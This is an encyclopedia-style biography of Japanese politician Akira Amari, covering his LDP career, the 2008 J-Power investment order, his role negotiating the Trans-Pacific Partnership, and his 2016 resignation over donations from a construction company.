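# Akira Amari: Japanese trade minister, Trans-Pacific Partnership negotiator and semiconductor advocate

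## Elections, ministries and how his party makes policy, 1983 to 2012

Akira Amari (born 27 August 1949) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. He sat in the House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, from December 1983 to October 2024. He served as labour minister, minister of economy, trade and industry, and minister of economic revitalization. As economic revitalization minister, he negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that twelve Pacific countries concluded in October 2015. He was LDP Secretary-General, the party's second most powerful official, for five weeks in 2021. In his last years in the Diet, he pressed for state support for semiconductors.

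Amari comes from Atsugi, in Kanagawa prefecture, south-west of Tokyo. He graduated in politics from Keio University in 1972, worked at Sony for two years, and left to become secretary to his father Tadashi, who represented Kanagawa's 3rd district in the House. In December 1983 Amari won a seat in the same district, aged 34. He ran for the New Liberal Club, a small party that LDP members had founded in 1976 after breaking with their leadership over corruption. The club dissolved in 1986 and Amari, like most of its members, joined the LDP.

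### Thirteen wins and a defeat

In 1983, the Kanagawa 3rd district elected several members. Each voter had a single vote, so candidates of a large party ran against one another as well as against the opposition. A reform in 1994 replaced these districts with single-seat ones and added regional lists, on which parties win seats in proportion to a second vote. Amari's base became Kanagawa's 13th district, in the Southern Kanto list region.

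Dual candidacy lets a candidate stand in a single-seat district and on the party's regional list at once, so a district loser can still win a list seat. Parties usually give their dual candidates the same list rank, and ties go to whoever lost most narrowly, measured as the loser's votes divided by the winner's. Someone who polls 90,000 against a winner's 100,000 scores 90 percent and takes a list seat ahead of a colleague on 80 percent. A party can also leave a district candidate off the list. The 2024 election bulletin of the LDP (自由民主党) has a notice to that effect in place of the photographs of several Southern Kanto candidates.

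| Election | Seat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Kanagawa 3rd | District win (New Liberal Club) |
| 1986 | Kanagawa 3rd | District win |
| 1990 | Kanagawa 3rd | District win |
| 1993 | Kanagawa 3rd | District win |
| 1996 | Southern Kanto | List win |
| 2000 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2003 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2005 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2009 | Southern Kanto | List win |
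| 2012 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2014 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2017 | Kanagawa 13th | District win |
| 2021 | Kanagawa 13th and Southern Kanto | District loss, list win |
| 2024 | Kanagawa 20th | Defeat |

Amari's official CV, *Minister in charge of Economic Revitalization*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, records ten election wins as of December 2012, matching the ten general elections held from 1983 to that month. He later won three more, for a total of thirteen.

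### How the LDP makes policy

When the LDP governs, the cabinet does not normally submit a bill to the Diet until the party has approved it, a custom that dates from the 1960s. Review starts in the LDP's Policy Research Council, which also works out party policy. Its divisions, which are committees of party members, roughly match the ministries. Ministry officials bring a draft to the relevant division, listen to objections, and often come back with changes. The council's senior members then consider the draft, and a separate party board, the General Council, gives final consent. After that, LDP members have to vote for the bill, so much of the bargaining is over before the Diet debate begins.

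Research commissions belong to the same council but study broader or longer-term subjects, such as taxation or energy, and can write proposals that no ministry has asked for. A lawmakers' league is a voluntary group of Diet members who press for one cause. It has no formal role in reviewing bills, but it can gather supporters' names, call in officials to explain themselves, and take a resolution to the prime minister. Factions are groups around a senior politician that for decades raised money for their members, traded votes in party leadership contests, and bargained over cabinet posts, largely on the basis of seniority.

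An LDP member without a ministry can still shape a budget. Ministries file their spending requests around the end of August, the Finance Ministry cuts them over the autumn, and the cabinet adopts a draft in late December. LDP divisions and commissions review the requests before ministries file them and lobby for them afterwards, while the party's tax commission largely settles the year's tax changes. Ministers often last a year or so, so a member who has followed one industry for twenty years will usually outlast several of them. Officials who want money for that industry have good reason to keep that member informed.

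Amari's career seems to fit this pattern. He was a vice-minister for international trade and industry in 1989, director of the LDP's trade and industry division in 1993, and chairman of the House's commerce and industry committee in 1995. He became chairman of the party's commission on small and medium-sized industry in 2000, chairman of the House budget committee in 2004, and acting chairman of the Policy Research Council in 2005. Most of these posts carried no executive authority, but nearly all of them concerned industry or money.

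### The labour and trade ministries

His first cabinet post was outside that field. Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi made him minister of labour on 30 July 1998. Amari had by then won five elections, about the number after which an LDP member could expect a ministry. He held the post until a change of cabinet on 5 October 1999. During his term the Diet revised the law on temporary agency work to allow it in most occupations, though it is unclear how much of that was Amari's doing.

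The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), responsible for industrial, trade and energy policy, suited him better. Shinzo Abe appointed him minister on 26 September 2006, and Yasuo Fukuda, who succeeded Abe a year later, kept him on until a reshuffle on 2 August 2008. In April 2007 Amari led a delegation of officials and company executives to Kazakhstan, a large uranium producer, to arrange supplies for Japan's reactors.

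The policy behind such trips predated his time as minister. The Basic Act on Energy Policy of 2002 required the government to adopt a national energy plan, and the first plan reached the Diet in October 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency summarizes its three policies as stable supply, a lighter burden on the environment and the use of market principles, with nuclear power and the nuclear fuel cycle (the reuse of spent reactor fuel) among the means. Amari often gets credit for the Act, but his CV mentions neither the Act nor any energy post in the party before 2008, so it remains uncertain how much he contributed.

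In September 2007, while Amari was at METI, the government extended the list of industries in which foreign investors must give notice before buying in, adding makers of carbon fibre, titanium alloys and optical lenses with possible military uses. According to *OECD 投資委員会の活動* (2009), an article in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's research journal, this was the first tightening of the investment rules in sixteen years. Eight months later Amari's ministry used those rules to block an investor, which no Japanese government had done before. The 2007 change points towards his later work on economic security, meaning policy that protects a country from pressure applied through trade, technology or supplies.

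### The J-Power order of May 2008

Electric Power Development Co., known as J-Power, is Japan's largest electricity wholesaler. It sold power from coal and hydroelectric plants to the ten regional utilities and was about to build its first nuclear plant, at Ohma in the far north of the main island. The state and the utilities had sold all their shares when the company listed in Tokyo in 2004.

The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund run by Christopher Hohn, became interested in J-Power a year later. In November 2005 its Asia director, John Ho, visited J-Power's headquarters to ask about plans for growth, according to The Japan Times' *TCI learned the hard way via J-Power play* (2009). Ho and Hohn thought the company had the cash to double its dividend. By March 2007 the fund held 9.9 percent, which was just below the threshold for a legally required review, according to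 the Daiwa Institute of Research analyst 藤島 in *ＴＣＩのＪパワー株買い増しに中止命令* (2008). Shareholders voted down TCI's call for a higher dividend that June, and in January 2008 the fund notified the government that it wanted to raise its stake to 20 percent.

The law was the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. At that time a foreign investor needed clearance to hold 10 percent or more of a listed company in a designated industry, such as electricity. The finance minister and the minister in charge of the industry examine whether the purchase could harm national security, disturb public order or hinder public safety. If they think it could, they first recommend that the investor change or drop the plan. The investor has ten days to answer, and if it refuses, the two ministers can issue a binding order under Article 27(10).

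METI and the Finance Ministry held six hearings with TCI from January. On 15 April an advisory council concluded that TCI's plan to raise its stake in J-Power could "disturb the maintenance of public order" (The Japan Times, *TCI turned down in bid to raise J-Power stake*, 2008). The council was concerned about the operation of transmission lines and Japan's policies on nuclear power and the fuel cycle. The government recommended on 16 April that TCI drop the plan, but TCI refused on 25 April. On 13 May the finance minister and Amari, as METI minister, ordered TCI to stop.

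*OECD 投資委員会の活動* sets out the ministries' three main reasons. First, TCI had changed the course of other companies as a minority shareholder, so a stake of 20 percent or less could still give it influence over J-Power. Second, when the ministries asked what exactly it wanted from J-Power's management, TCI gave no policy on avoiding harm to the nuclear project, on cuts to investment and repairs, or on damage to the company's finances. Third, TCI's one concession, an offer not to vote its additional shares on resolutions about nuclear plants or transmission lines, looked weak because such resolutions hardly ever come before shareholders and the ministries saw no sure legal way to void votes cast in breach of the promise.

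Nobuhiko Sasaki, a METI official, told American diplomats that TCI's profit targets, a 10 percent return on equity and 4 percent on assets, would drain the budgets for investment and maintenance and put Ohma at risk, according to a leaked cable from US Embassy Tokyo, *METI Orders TCI to Cancel J-Power Investment Plans* (2008). He cited Deutsche Börse's bid for the London Stock Exchange, which TCI had helped to defeat, and the sale of the Dutch bank ABN Amro. TCI's lawyer replied that the higher dividend would cost about $100 million, compared with roughly $1 billion of planned investment over three years. The diplomats thought that TCI would not acknowledge how much Ohma mattered to the government, and that the government failed to see that TCI's proposals would probably have strengthened J-Power's finances.

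METI was hardly a neutral judge of Ohma, because it made nuclear policy and licensed the plant during the dispute. *J-Power Given Permit For Ohma ABWR Full-MOX Unit* (Dalton, 2008) reported the permit on 30 April, five days after TCI's refusal. When other governments raised the case at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, Japan said the minister's double role was an advantage because it kept nuclear policy and investment review consistent.

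TCI called the government's premises false and said the review "lacked transparency", according to The Japan Times' *TCI defies Japan's request to drop attempt to expand J-Power stake* (2008). The fund also asked the British government for reciprocal sanctions and complained to the European Commission, whose trade commissioner, Peter Mandelson, then criticized Japan as a "closed market", according to The Independent's *TCI sets up rebellion at Japanese nuclear group's AGM*. The complaint about transparency seems exaggerated given how many hearings there were. The charge that METI never looked for a compromise has more merit. Sasaki had told the diplomats in April that the law did not let METI bargain with an investor, but US Embassy Tokyo (2008) pointed out that Article 27 expressly allowed the government to recommend changes to an investment instead of ending it.

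The most damaging objection came from inside Japan. An *Asahi Shimbun* editorial argued that if short-term shareholders threaten the power supply, Japanese funds do so as much as foreign ones, yet the Act did not cover Japanese funds. It added that if the fears were justified, the privatization of J-Power had been flawed from the start. US Embassy Tokyo's *Press Critical of J-Power Decision* (2008) summarizes the editorial and similar criticism from the business daily *Nikkei*. Even a cabinet colleague distanced himself from the decision. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Yoshimi Watanabe, Minister for Financial Services* (2008), Watanabe stressed that the decision belonged to the finance and METI ministers, and remarked that nobody had explained what would happen if the fund were a domestic one.

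Japan replied at the OECD that its electricity and reactor laws regulate how a company runs its plants but cannot make it build new ones. A shareholder could therefore withhold the money Ohma needed without breaking any rule, which left only the investment law to prevent this. Most OECD members accepted the explanation, but the prevailing view was still that a law for the power industry should have dealt with the problem, with investment controls as a last resort. The former ambassador 角田 (2008) defended the order in *外資電源開発株買増しへの政府中止勧告を支持する*, calling the judgement reasonable and repeating the government's point that this was the one exception among about 760 notifications in three years.

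TCI's 9.9 percent stake still allowed it to put proposals to the shareholders' meeting. It asked for a dividend of 120 yen a share, or failing that 80, instead of 60. It also wanted at least three outside directors, a share buyback, and a limit of 5 billion yen on J-Power's shareholdings in other companies, which stood at 68 billion yen. The proposals all failed on 26 June. TCI blamed shareholders with business ties to J-Power and claimed that most of the others had backed it. On 14 July it announced that it would not appeal, though it rejected the order's "conclusion or the logic". US Embassy Tokyo's *TCI Hoists the White Flag in J-Power Case* (2008) quotes the statement.

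None of these accounts quotes Amari. The order needed his authority and was his responsibility as minister, but the arguments on record are those of officials, and it is unclear whether he pushed for the order or approved their proposal. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes it as the only such order ever issued. The next public recommendation to drop an investment came in April 2026, over the machine-tool maker Makino, and that investor complied. Screening now covers much smaller stakes. *対内直接投資審査制度について* (2021), a briefing by 財務省 (the Finance Ministry), reports that the threshold for listed companies fell from 10 percent to 1 percent in 2020.

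### Regulatory reform and opposition, 2008 to 2012

Amari continued to work on energy policy after leaving METI, becoming chairman of the LDP's research commission on oil, resources and energy policy the same month. He returned to the cabinet within weeks, when Taro Aso, who replaced Fukuda as prime minister, made him minister of state for regulatory reform on 24 September 2008. The post had far less administrative machinery than METI. He relied mainly on a council that monitored a three-year deregulation programme and could require the heads of government bodies to provide documents and explanations. Changing a rule still required the consent of the ministry responsible for it.

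The LDP lost the August 2009 general election and left government. For the next three years, Amari held only party posts. He returned to the energy commission in October 2010, ran the party's public relations from October 2011, and a month later took over its commission on the economy and public finance. Abe won back the party leadership in September 2012 and put him in charge of the whole Policy Research Council. Amari chaired it for three months, until the LDP won the December election and he returned to government.

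## Economic revitalization minister and Trans-Pacific Partnership negotiator, 2012 to 2016

Abe became prime minister again on 26 December 2012 and gave Amari the new post of minister in charge of economic revitalization. Amari was also minister of state for economic and fiscal policy and was responsible for tax and social security reform. These posts did not give him a large ministry like METI, so his influence depended on a new coordinating body, the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, which Abe led and every minister belonged to. The cabinet intended it as a "control tower" for economic policy and made Amari one of its two vice chiefs, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Establishment of the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization* (2012). Two months later Abe told ministers to coordinate their growth measures closely with Amari.

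Abe's programme, "Abenomics", had three "arrows": monetary easing, government spending and structural reform to raise growth. Amari's headquarters was responsible for the third, which was the hardest to deliver. He also mediated between Abe, who favoured spending, and the finance minister, Taro Aso, who wanted fiscal discipline. In January 2016, The Diplomat, citing the daily *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported fears that Abenomics would suffer without him.

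### Robots, data and artificial intelligence

The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization set out the third arrow in a growth strategy, which the cabinet approved in June 2013 and then revised every year. The 2014 revision has a section on a "new Industrial Revolution driven by robots", and the headquarters followed it with a five-year plan, *New Robot Strategy* (2015). Japan supplied about half the world's industrial robots by value in 2012, but most of them did fixed tasks in car and electronics factories. The planners worried that American and European companies were moving faster to connect robots to networks and use the data they collected. They wanted smaller robots with interchangeable parts, which small companies could afford. They also widened the meaning of "robot" to include cars, phones and household appliances with sensors and artificial intelligence (AI), and suggested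 that AI software alone might eventually count as a robot.

The 2015 revision moved on from robots to data and AI in general, which the government called the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The government expected AI, large data sets and connected devices to ease the labour shortage in an ageing country, but thought they could also quickly make established companies uncompetitive and skilled workers' knowledge obsolete. In the Cabinet Secretariat's outline, it admitted that Japan was "a little behind" and could not risk trial and error.

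The accompanying final action plan set deadlines, but its measures were mostly preparatory. By the end of 2015, companies, universities and officials would form a council to examine new data-based business models. By March 2016, the government would write a standard contract for companies that share data, and its science council would choose which basic technologies to support, including AI. Research would begin the following fiscal year. The government also promised to study when and how AI would change industries and jobs. Analysts doubted that the June draft had enough substance to revive the economy, according to Business Recorder's *Japan growth strategy sets sights on shift to IT, economists sceptical* (2015).

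Another growth plan, from January 2016, promoted "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society that combines the digital and physical worlds through AI, data and robots. Amari oversaw this work, but every ministry was represented at the headquarters, and it is unclear which of the AI ideas were his.

### Japan joins the TPP talks

The TPP grew out of a 2006 pact between Singapore, Chile, New Zealand and Brunei, and became much larger once the United States joined. The Democratic Party of Japan, in government from 2009 to 2012, wanted to take part but gave way to resistance from farm groups and its own agriculture minister. Before the December 2012 election, the LDP pledged to stay out as long as entry required a promise to abolish all tariffs "with no sanctuary".

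Abe met President Barack Obama in February 2013, received an assurance that no such promise was necessary, and announced on 15 March that Japan would join. He put Amari in charge of coordination. In April Amari took over a task force that started with 65 members, according to WTO Center's *Japan* (2013). Japan entered the talks in July.

The government expected a modest economic gain of 0.66 percent of GDP, about ¥3.2 trillion, and a fall of ¥3 trillion a year in farm, fishery and forestry output if all tariffs were removed, according to The Japan Times' *Abe declares Japan will join TPP free trade process* (2013). Davis (2019), in *Japan*, argues that such gains could not have overcome the farm lobby without Abe's foreign policy aims of closer ties with the United States and a counterweight to China. The TPP also suited Abenomics because it would expose Japanese industries to foreign competition.

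Farm cooperatives had collected more than 11 million signatures against joining, equal to over a tenth of the electorate. They warned of a loss of sovereignty and wanted five product groups left out of the talks: rice, wheat and barley, beef and pork, dairy products, and sugar. The Diet passed resolutions against opening up the five groups. The Democratic Party, now in opposition, could hardly attack the TPP itself, so it accused the LDP of breaking its election promise.

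Abe answered most of these points when he announced his decision, in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe* (2013). He argued that the LDP had promised to oppose entry only under the "no sanctuary" condition, which no longer applied. He said the forecast for farming assumed that every tariff would disappear at once with no help for farmers, which would never happen. He added that farming was already in decline, with an average age of 66 and abandoned fields almost equal in area to Saitama prefecture. On sovereignty, he replied that all members would cut tariffs by negotiation. He conceded that a latecomer could hardly reopen rules that the others had settled, but said they had agreed little on tariffs so far. His reply about the election promise was accurate, but it did not commit him to the farmers' demand for no tariff cuts at all on the five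 groups.

### "Team Amari"

In earlier trade talks, Japan had usually sent several ministers, each negotiating over their own ministry's products. Amari gave his own account of how he changed this in a September 2022 interview with the Japan Economic Foundation, *Late Prime Minister Abe's Legacy in Trade Policy in Japan*. The interview came seven years after the deal and two months after Abe's assassination.

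Amari recalled that the Americans at first went around him, taking farm questions to the agriculture minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, or asking Abe's staff whether Japan could concede more. He had the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, call the ministers of foreign affairs, trade and agriculture to a private meeting. Amari threatened to resign if any of them contradicted him, and said that whoever did so could finish the talks in his place. Abe then agreed that Amari's words in the negotiations would count as his own. The trade minister in Amari's account is Toshimitsu Motegi, who left METI in September 2014, so the meeting probably took place before then.

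Amari next told the officials, who were used to carrying messages from their home ministries, that he was now their boss. He promised the group leaders the postings they wanted if the talks succeeded. As evidence that this worked, Amari cites a story from Hiroshi Oe, the deputy chief negotiator. Oe had found Makoto Osawa, an agriculture ministry official, shouting at his own ministry over the phone that nobody would accept the figures it was proposing.

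Having one person speak for Japan also made it easier to withdraw an offer. When the Americans cited a figure that an agriculture official had given them in confidence, Amari declared it invalid and told them to call Abe if they doubted him. He had already asked LDP members with influence over farm policy for the minimum terms they could persuade the party to accept, and the agriculture ministry had given him a set of final concessions to hold in reserve. Amari said he never needed them, but he gave no figures, so the claim is difficult to check.

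This account has some support from a January 2016 article in The Diplomat, which described him as the only cabinet minister who knew all the background to the talks. Scholars, however, give more credit to Abe. The Asan Forum's *Japan and the TPP Conclusion* attributes Japan's large farm concessions partly to Abe's campaign against JA Zenchu, the national body of the farm cooperatives. A 2015 law ended JA Zenchu's legal authority over local cooperatives. Davis mentions changes in how the government worked, but also points to foreign policy and the ruling coalition's two-thirds majority in the House.

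These explanations are compatible, since Amari's threats would have meant little without Abe and Suga's support. Amari thought seniority was essential because the other three ministers had worked under him on legislation for years, and he doubted that a junior minister could have given them orders.

### Froman and the stalemate of April 2014

Amari's main counterpart was Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative. Froman wanted Japan to open its farm markets, and Amari wanted the United States to drop its tariffs on cars and car parts. Japan had already conceded much on cars as a condition of joining the talks, by letting the United States phase out its car tariff over the longest period in the agreement. A senior Japanese official later complained that Japan had given up too much to join, according to The Asan Forum. The concession also left Amari with less to gain in return for concessions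 on beef and pork.

Amari and Froman negotiated around the obvious deadline of Obama's visit to Tokyo in April 2014, but Obama left without an agreement on farm products or cars, and the two governments announced only that they saw a way forward. In May five American farm associations protested about statements Amari had made at a ministers' meeting, according to the Wilson Center's *TPP and the Political Economy of U.S.-Japan Trade Negotiations*. A broader coalition asked Froman's office to consider finishing the TPP without Japan. Meanwhile, American negotiators hinted that they did not expect a better offer on beef and pork. Amari's refusals may have convinced them, or they may have been preparing their own farmers for a compromise.

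Amari recalled that he often said no to the Americans and explained each time that he did so because he wanted a deal. At one meeting of ministers, his chief negotiator expected several countries to reject an American proposal and advised him to let them speak first. The Americans asked twice whether everyone could accept it, and nobody spoke. Amari then objected, the ministers postponed the proposal, and other delegations thanked him afterwards. He also argued to Froman that Japan was negotiating despite opposition at home because American involvement kept East Asia stable.

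### The Atlanta deal

Ministers failed to conclude the negotiations in Hawaii in July 2015, and Amari cited a clash over intellectual property. They met again in Atlanta on 30 September for talks scheduled to last two days and reached agreement on 5 October.

Rules on car parts were one of the last obstacles to the TPP. To be traded duty-free, a car needed a minimum share of parts from member countries. Japan wanted a low minimum because its manufacturers buy parts in Thailand and China, which were outside the TPP, and it had agreed with the United States on 45 percent for vehicles. Canada and Mexico wanted the 62.5 percent required by their existing agreement with the United States. They settled for 45 percent, along with a Japanese proposal that let some outside parts count as local if the essential ones came from members. Japan considered this equivalent to a 30 percent minimum.

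Under the agreement, the 2.5 percent American tariff on Japanese cars would begin to fall only in year 15 and reach zero in year 25. Japan gained more on car parts, since 87 percent of the American tariffs on them would end immediately, saving Japanese makers an estimated ¥50 billion a year.

Japan's 38.5 percent beef tariff, by contrast, would fall to 27.5 percent when the agreement took effect, according to the schedule in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. Nine equal yearly cuts would then bring it to 20 percent, and six larger equal cuts would bring it to 9 percent in year 16, where it would stay.

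| Stage | Beef tariff | Duty on ¥1,000 of beef |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 38.5% | ¥385 |
| Year 1 | 27.5% | ¥275 |
| Year 2 | about 26.7% | ¥267 |
| Year 10 | 20% | ¥200 |
| Year 11 | about 18.2% | ¥182 |
| Year 16 onwards | 9% | ¥90 |

More than a third of the total cut comes in the first year. Japan kept a safeguard that raises the tariff if a year's imports exceed a set threshold. The threshold starts at 590,000 tonnes and the higher rate at the old 38.5 percent. The threshold then rises, and the higher rate falls to 18 percent by year 15.

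Rice farmers did better because Japan kept its rice tariff, though it offered a new import quota of 50,000 tonnes, rising to 70,000. Across all five groups, 174 of 586 tariff lines (separately listed products) would become duty-free. Japan promised to abolish 95 percent of its tariffs overall, compared with 99 to 100 percent for other members, according to an article for the Japan Economic Foundation. Japan still conceded more than it had in any earlier agreement.

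Amari could therefore say that he had won exceptions no other member had. But the government had not protected the five groups as the Diet's resolutions had called for. It seems to have expected anger in the countryside, and it prepared several years of aid for farmers before the 2016 upper house election. Amari recalled that even core supporters in his district had threatened to withdraw their backing over the TPP.

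### After the American withdrawal

Amari resigned from the cabinet in January 2016, a week before the twelve countries signed the TPP. Japan was among the first to ratify it, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The agreement could take effect only if countries with 85 percent of the members' combined GDP ratified it, which was impossible without the United States.

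Japan then led the remaining eleven members in negotiating a replacement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect on 30 December 2018. It kept most of the original text but suspended some provisions, many of which the United States had wanted. Amari's successors negotiated the new agreement, but its tariff terms were largely those he had negotiated. Davis cites an estimate that it would raise world income by $147 billion a year, compared with $492 billion for the agreement with the United States, and that Japan's own gain would be almost a third smaller.

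Japan went ahead with the beef tariff cuts for CPTPP members, whose rate fell to 26.6 percent in April 2019 and will reach 9 percent in fiscal 2033, according to USDA's *CPTPP Changes to Japanese Beef Market* (2018). American exporters still paid 38.5 percent, about ¥119 more on every ¥1,000 of beef than their Australian and Canadian competitors. A bilateral agreement in 2019 gave American exporters the lower rates too. If American imports ever trigger the safeguard, the agreement commits Japan to talks on raising the trigger level, a term that USTR's *Provisions of the US-Japan Trade Agreement* describes as unique to that agreement.

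In return, Japan got only a promise of later talks on ending the car tariff, and those talks stalled. Amari thought nobody could have won more from Trump. When Trump's new tariffs forced Japan back into negotiations in 2025, the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, chose Ryosei Akazawa, who held Amari's old post, to lead them. Hayashi, the former agriculture minister, co-chaired the task force on the talks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan PM Ishiba Orders Task Force on U.S. Tariff Talks* (2025).

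Amari still saw the agreement as a way to set rules for China. In October 2015 he had said that new members would have to accept the existing terms, and the government then hoped that China might eventually join on those terms. By 2022 he opposed Chinese membership, because he believed the other members could not control China without the United States. He also criticized the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, President Joe Biden's substitute for the TPP, because it offered Asian countries no new access to the American market. He wanted Britain to join, but only on the full original terms, because relaxing them would make it easier for China to enter. Britain joined the CPTPP in December 2024.

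## The 2016 resignation, the 2021 party post and the loss of his seat

Amari resigned from the cabinet on 28 January 2016, a week before the TPP signing, over money from a construction company. On 21 January the weekly magazine *Shukan Bunshun* had alleged that he and two of his secretaries had accepted donations, meals and entertainment worth at least ¥12 million since 2013, as The Japan Times reported that day. The company, based in Shiroi, Chiba prefecture, supposedly wanted help in a compensation dispute with the Urban Renaissance Agency, the state housing and redevelopment body. The magazine's main witness was Takeshi Isshiki, a company employee who said he had provided the money and had kept recordings, photographs and notes. Amari admitted receiving ¥1 million in person but denied using his influence for the company, and prosecutors never charged him.

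### The road in Chiba

The company was Satsuma Kogyo, and the dispute concerned the Chiba New Town Northern Ring Road, an 11-kilometre route planned in 1967. UR was responsible for a gap of about 450 metres and for negotiating compensation there. Before building, it had to dig out 46,800 cubic metres of illegally buried industrial waste, and Satsuma Kogyo's offices and dormitories were in the way.

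Amari's secretaries were meeting UR staff by June 2013. In August UR paid the company about ¥220 million to move and rebuild its offices, according to Friday Digital's *Overgrown with Summer Weeds*, which revisited the site nine years after the scandal. That month one of the secretaries received ¥5 million from the company. The timing looks bad, but the buildings did obstruct the work, so UR would have had to pay something. Nobody has established how much less it would have paid if the secretaries had not been involved.

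The ¥220 million did not end the dispute. The company found waste under the site of its new offices and could not build there. In July 2015 UR proposed that it move to a different site, but the two sides could not agree on the extra compensation, and roadworks stopped that December. *Shukan Bunshun* published Isshiki's story a few weeks later. *The Diplomat* wrote that he seemed frustrated that the secretaries had enjoyed his hospitality but made little effort with UR. If so, his complaint casts some doubt on the idea that the company got what it paid for, at least in the later talks.

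UR denied that the secretaries had pressed it to favour the company. On 1 February 2016 it released its staff's notes of ten meetings with four of Amari's secretaries between June 2013 and January 2016, according to The Japan Times. Amari's critics drew much of their material from these notes.

### What Amari admitted

Amari's account changed within a week. On the day the article appeared, he told the Diet that he had not yet read it and had done nothing to make people point fingers at him. He also said at first that he did not remember the cash, and that it would have been odd to take an envelope of money and put it straight into his jacket, according to Xinhua's *Japan's economy minister resigns over bribery scandal* (2016). On 25 January he suggested that the other side had laid traps from the beginning by secretly recording and photographing him and his staff, according to the Shanghai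 daily Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2016). Three days later he acknowledged receiving the money.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Amari's account on 28 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | A secretary | ¥5 million | The secretary spent ¥3 million of it himself |
| 14 November 2013 | Amari, at his ministerial office | ¥500,000 | He received it and told staff to record it as a donation |
| 1 February 2014 | Amari, at his office in Yamato | ¥500,000 | He received it and told staff to record it as a donation |

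These payments add up to half of the ¥12 million the magazine alleged, a total Amari did not confirm. The Diplomat reported that two other aides had accepted meals and drinks from the company.

The company's president, Hiroyoshi Teradoko, handed over the November payment with a box of *yokan*, a bean jelly often given as a present. Amari said his party branch had recorded both payments as a single donation on 4 February 2014, so he had complied with the Political Funds Control Law, under which political organizations report their donations. He denied keeping the cash. DW's *Japan's economy minister quits* (2016) quotes him as saying that doing so would have "degraded my dignity not only as a politician but also as a person". He also denied taking part in the talks with UR and said the secretaries had never intervened over the amount of compensation.

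Amari said he was resigning to take responsibility for his staff. He added that Japan was close to escaping deflation and that he did not want to hold up the government's economic bills. The LDP also faced an upper house election that summer, and a minister under daily questioning would have been a liability. The Japan Times reported that Abe had hoped to keep Amari but named Nobuteru Ishihara to replace him the same day.

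### The case against his explanation

Opposition members doubted Amari's claim that he could not remember clearly, even before they had heard his full account. Kumiko Hayashi, speaking for the Democratic Party in the upper house on 28 January, found it hard to believe that anyone could be vague about receiving ¥500,000 twice. She said that ¥1 million was half a year's income for many of the working poor, and that if Amari really had forgotten, his sense of money was far removed from that of ordinary people.

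Her colleague Kensuke Onishi (大西健介) raised more specific objections in the House budget committee on 3 February. He asked whether the ¥1 million in the party branch's accounts was the cash Amari had received or a separate donation from the same company, and whether an itemized record existed. He also questioned whether the branch could properly combine payments from two calendar years in one entry.

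Onishi then compared UR's notes with Amari's claim that the secretaries had stayed out of the bargaining over money. In one note, a secretary suggests that UR might add "a little extra". In another, a secretary asks how much the company wants and offers to find out. The notes also include a request to let Amari's office save face, and a reply from UR that the office would do better not to involve itself further. These remarks are hard to reconcile with Amari's account because they show his staff discussing the amount. However, UR's reply suggests that its officials felt able to refuse.

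Onishi also rejected the suggestion of a trap. He argued that a trap would be no defence to a crime, and that someone who only wanted recordings would hardly have kept up the payments and hospitality for two and a half years. The company's president chaired a group of Amari's supporters in Chiba, and Isshiki had been invited to the prime minister's cherry-blossom party, so both were known to Amari's office. Noritoshi Ishida, policy chief of the LDP's coalition partner, Komeito, said on television on 31 January that Amari's first duty was to explain himself and that resigning did not end the matter.

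### The law and the decision not to prosecute

The law at issue took effect in 2001 and punishes politicians who profit from using their influence. To convict a Diet member, prosecutors must prove that somebody asked the member to intervene with a public employee over a government contract or an administrative decision about a particular person or company. They must also prove that the member used influence derived from official powers and accepted money or another benefit as a reward. Employees of bodies in which the state holds at least half the capital count as public employees, so the law covered intervention with UR's staff. The law also applies to secretaries who use their employer's influence, but their maximum prison sentence is two years instead of three.

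The law does not require the public employee to have done anything improper, but it is difficult to use because prosecutors must prove official influence. A secretary who telephones an agency to ask about a constituent's case has probably committed no crime, even if the constituent pays for the call, but one who warns that the member will raise the case in the Diet unless the agency gives way probably has. UR's insistence that it had felt no pressure was therefore a serious obstacle to a prosecution, regardless of what the company expected for its money.

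A citizens' group that monitors political money was among those who filed criminal complaints, and Tokyo prosecutors searched UR. On 31 May 2016 the prosecutors decided not to charge Amari or two former secretaries, citing insufficient evidence. They also dropped the allegation that the three had broken the Political Funds Control Law by leaving part of the company's money out of their reports. A decision not to charge for lack of evidence does not confirm Amari's version of events.

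An editorial in The Japan Times blamed the law, which prosecutors had never used against a Diet member in its fifteen years, and called for a stronger one. It also criticized Amari's silence. When he resigned, he had promised to investigate further and publish his findings, but he then stayed away from the Diet for more than four months, citing a sleep disorder. The illness may have been genuine, but his absence meant he took no questions there while the affair was at its height. The Japan Times reported that he reappeared on 6 June, less than a week after the prosecutors' decision, to apologize for the "nuisance and worries" he had caused and announce that he would return to politics "step by step". He again denied wrongdoing and said he had asked his lawyers to resume their inquiry.

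Japanese prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge, and people who object can ask a Committee for Inquest of Prosecution to review a decision, as Japan's Ministry of Justice explains in *Section 1 Involvement of Victims in Criminal Proceedings*. Each committee has eleven citizens chosen by lot. It can approve the decision, call it unjust, or find that the suspect should stand trial, a finding that requires eight votes. Only that last finding can lead to a compulsory indictment, and only if the committee repeats it after a second review.

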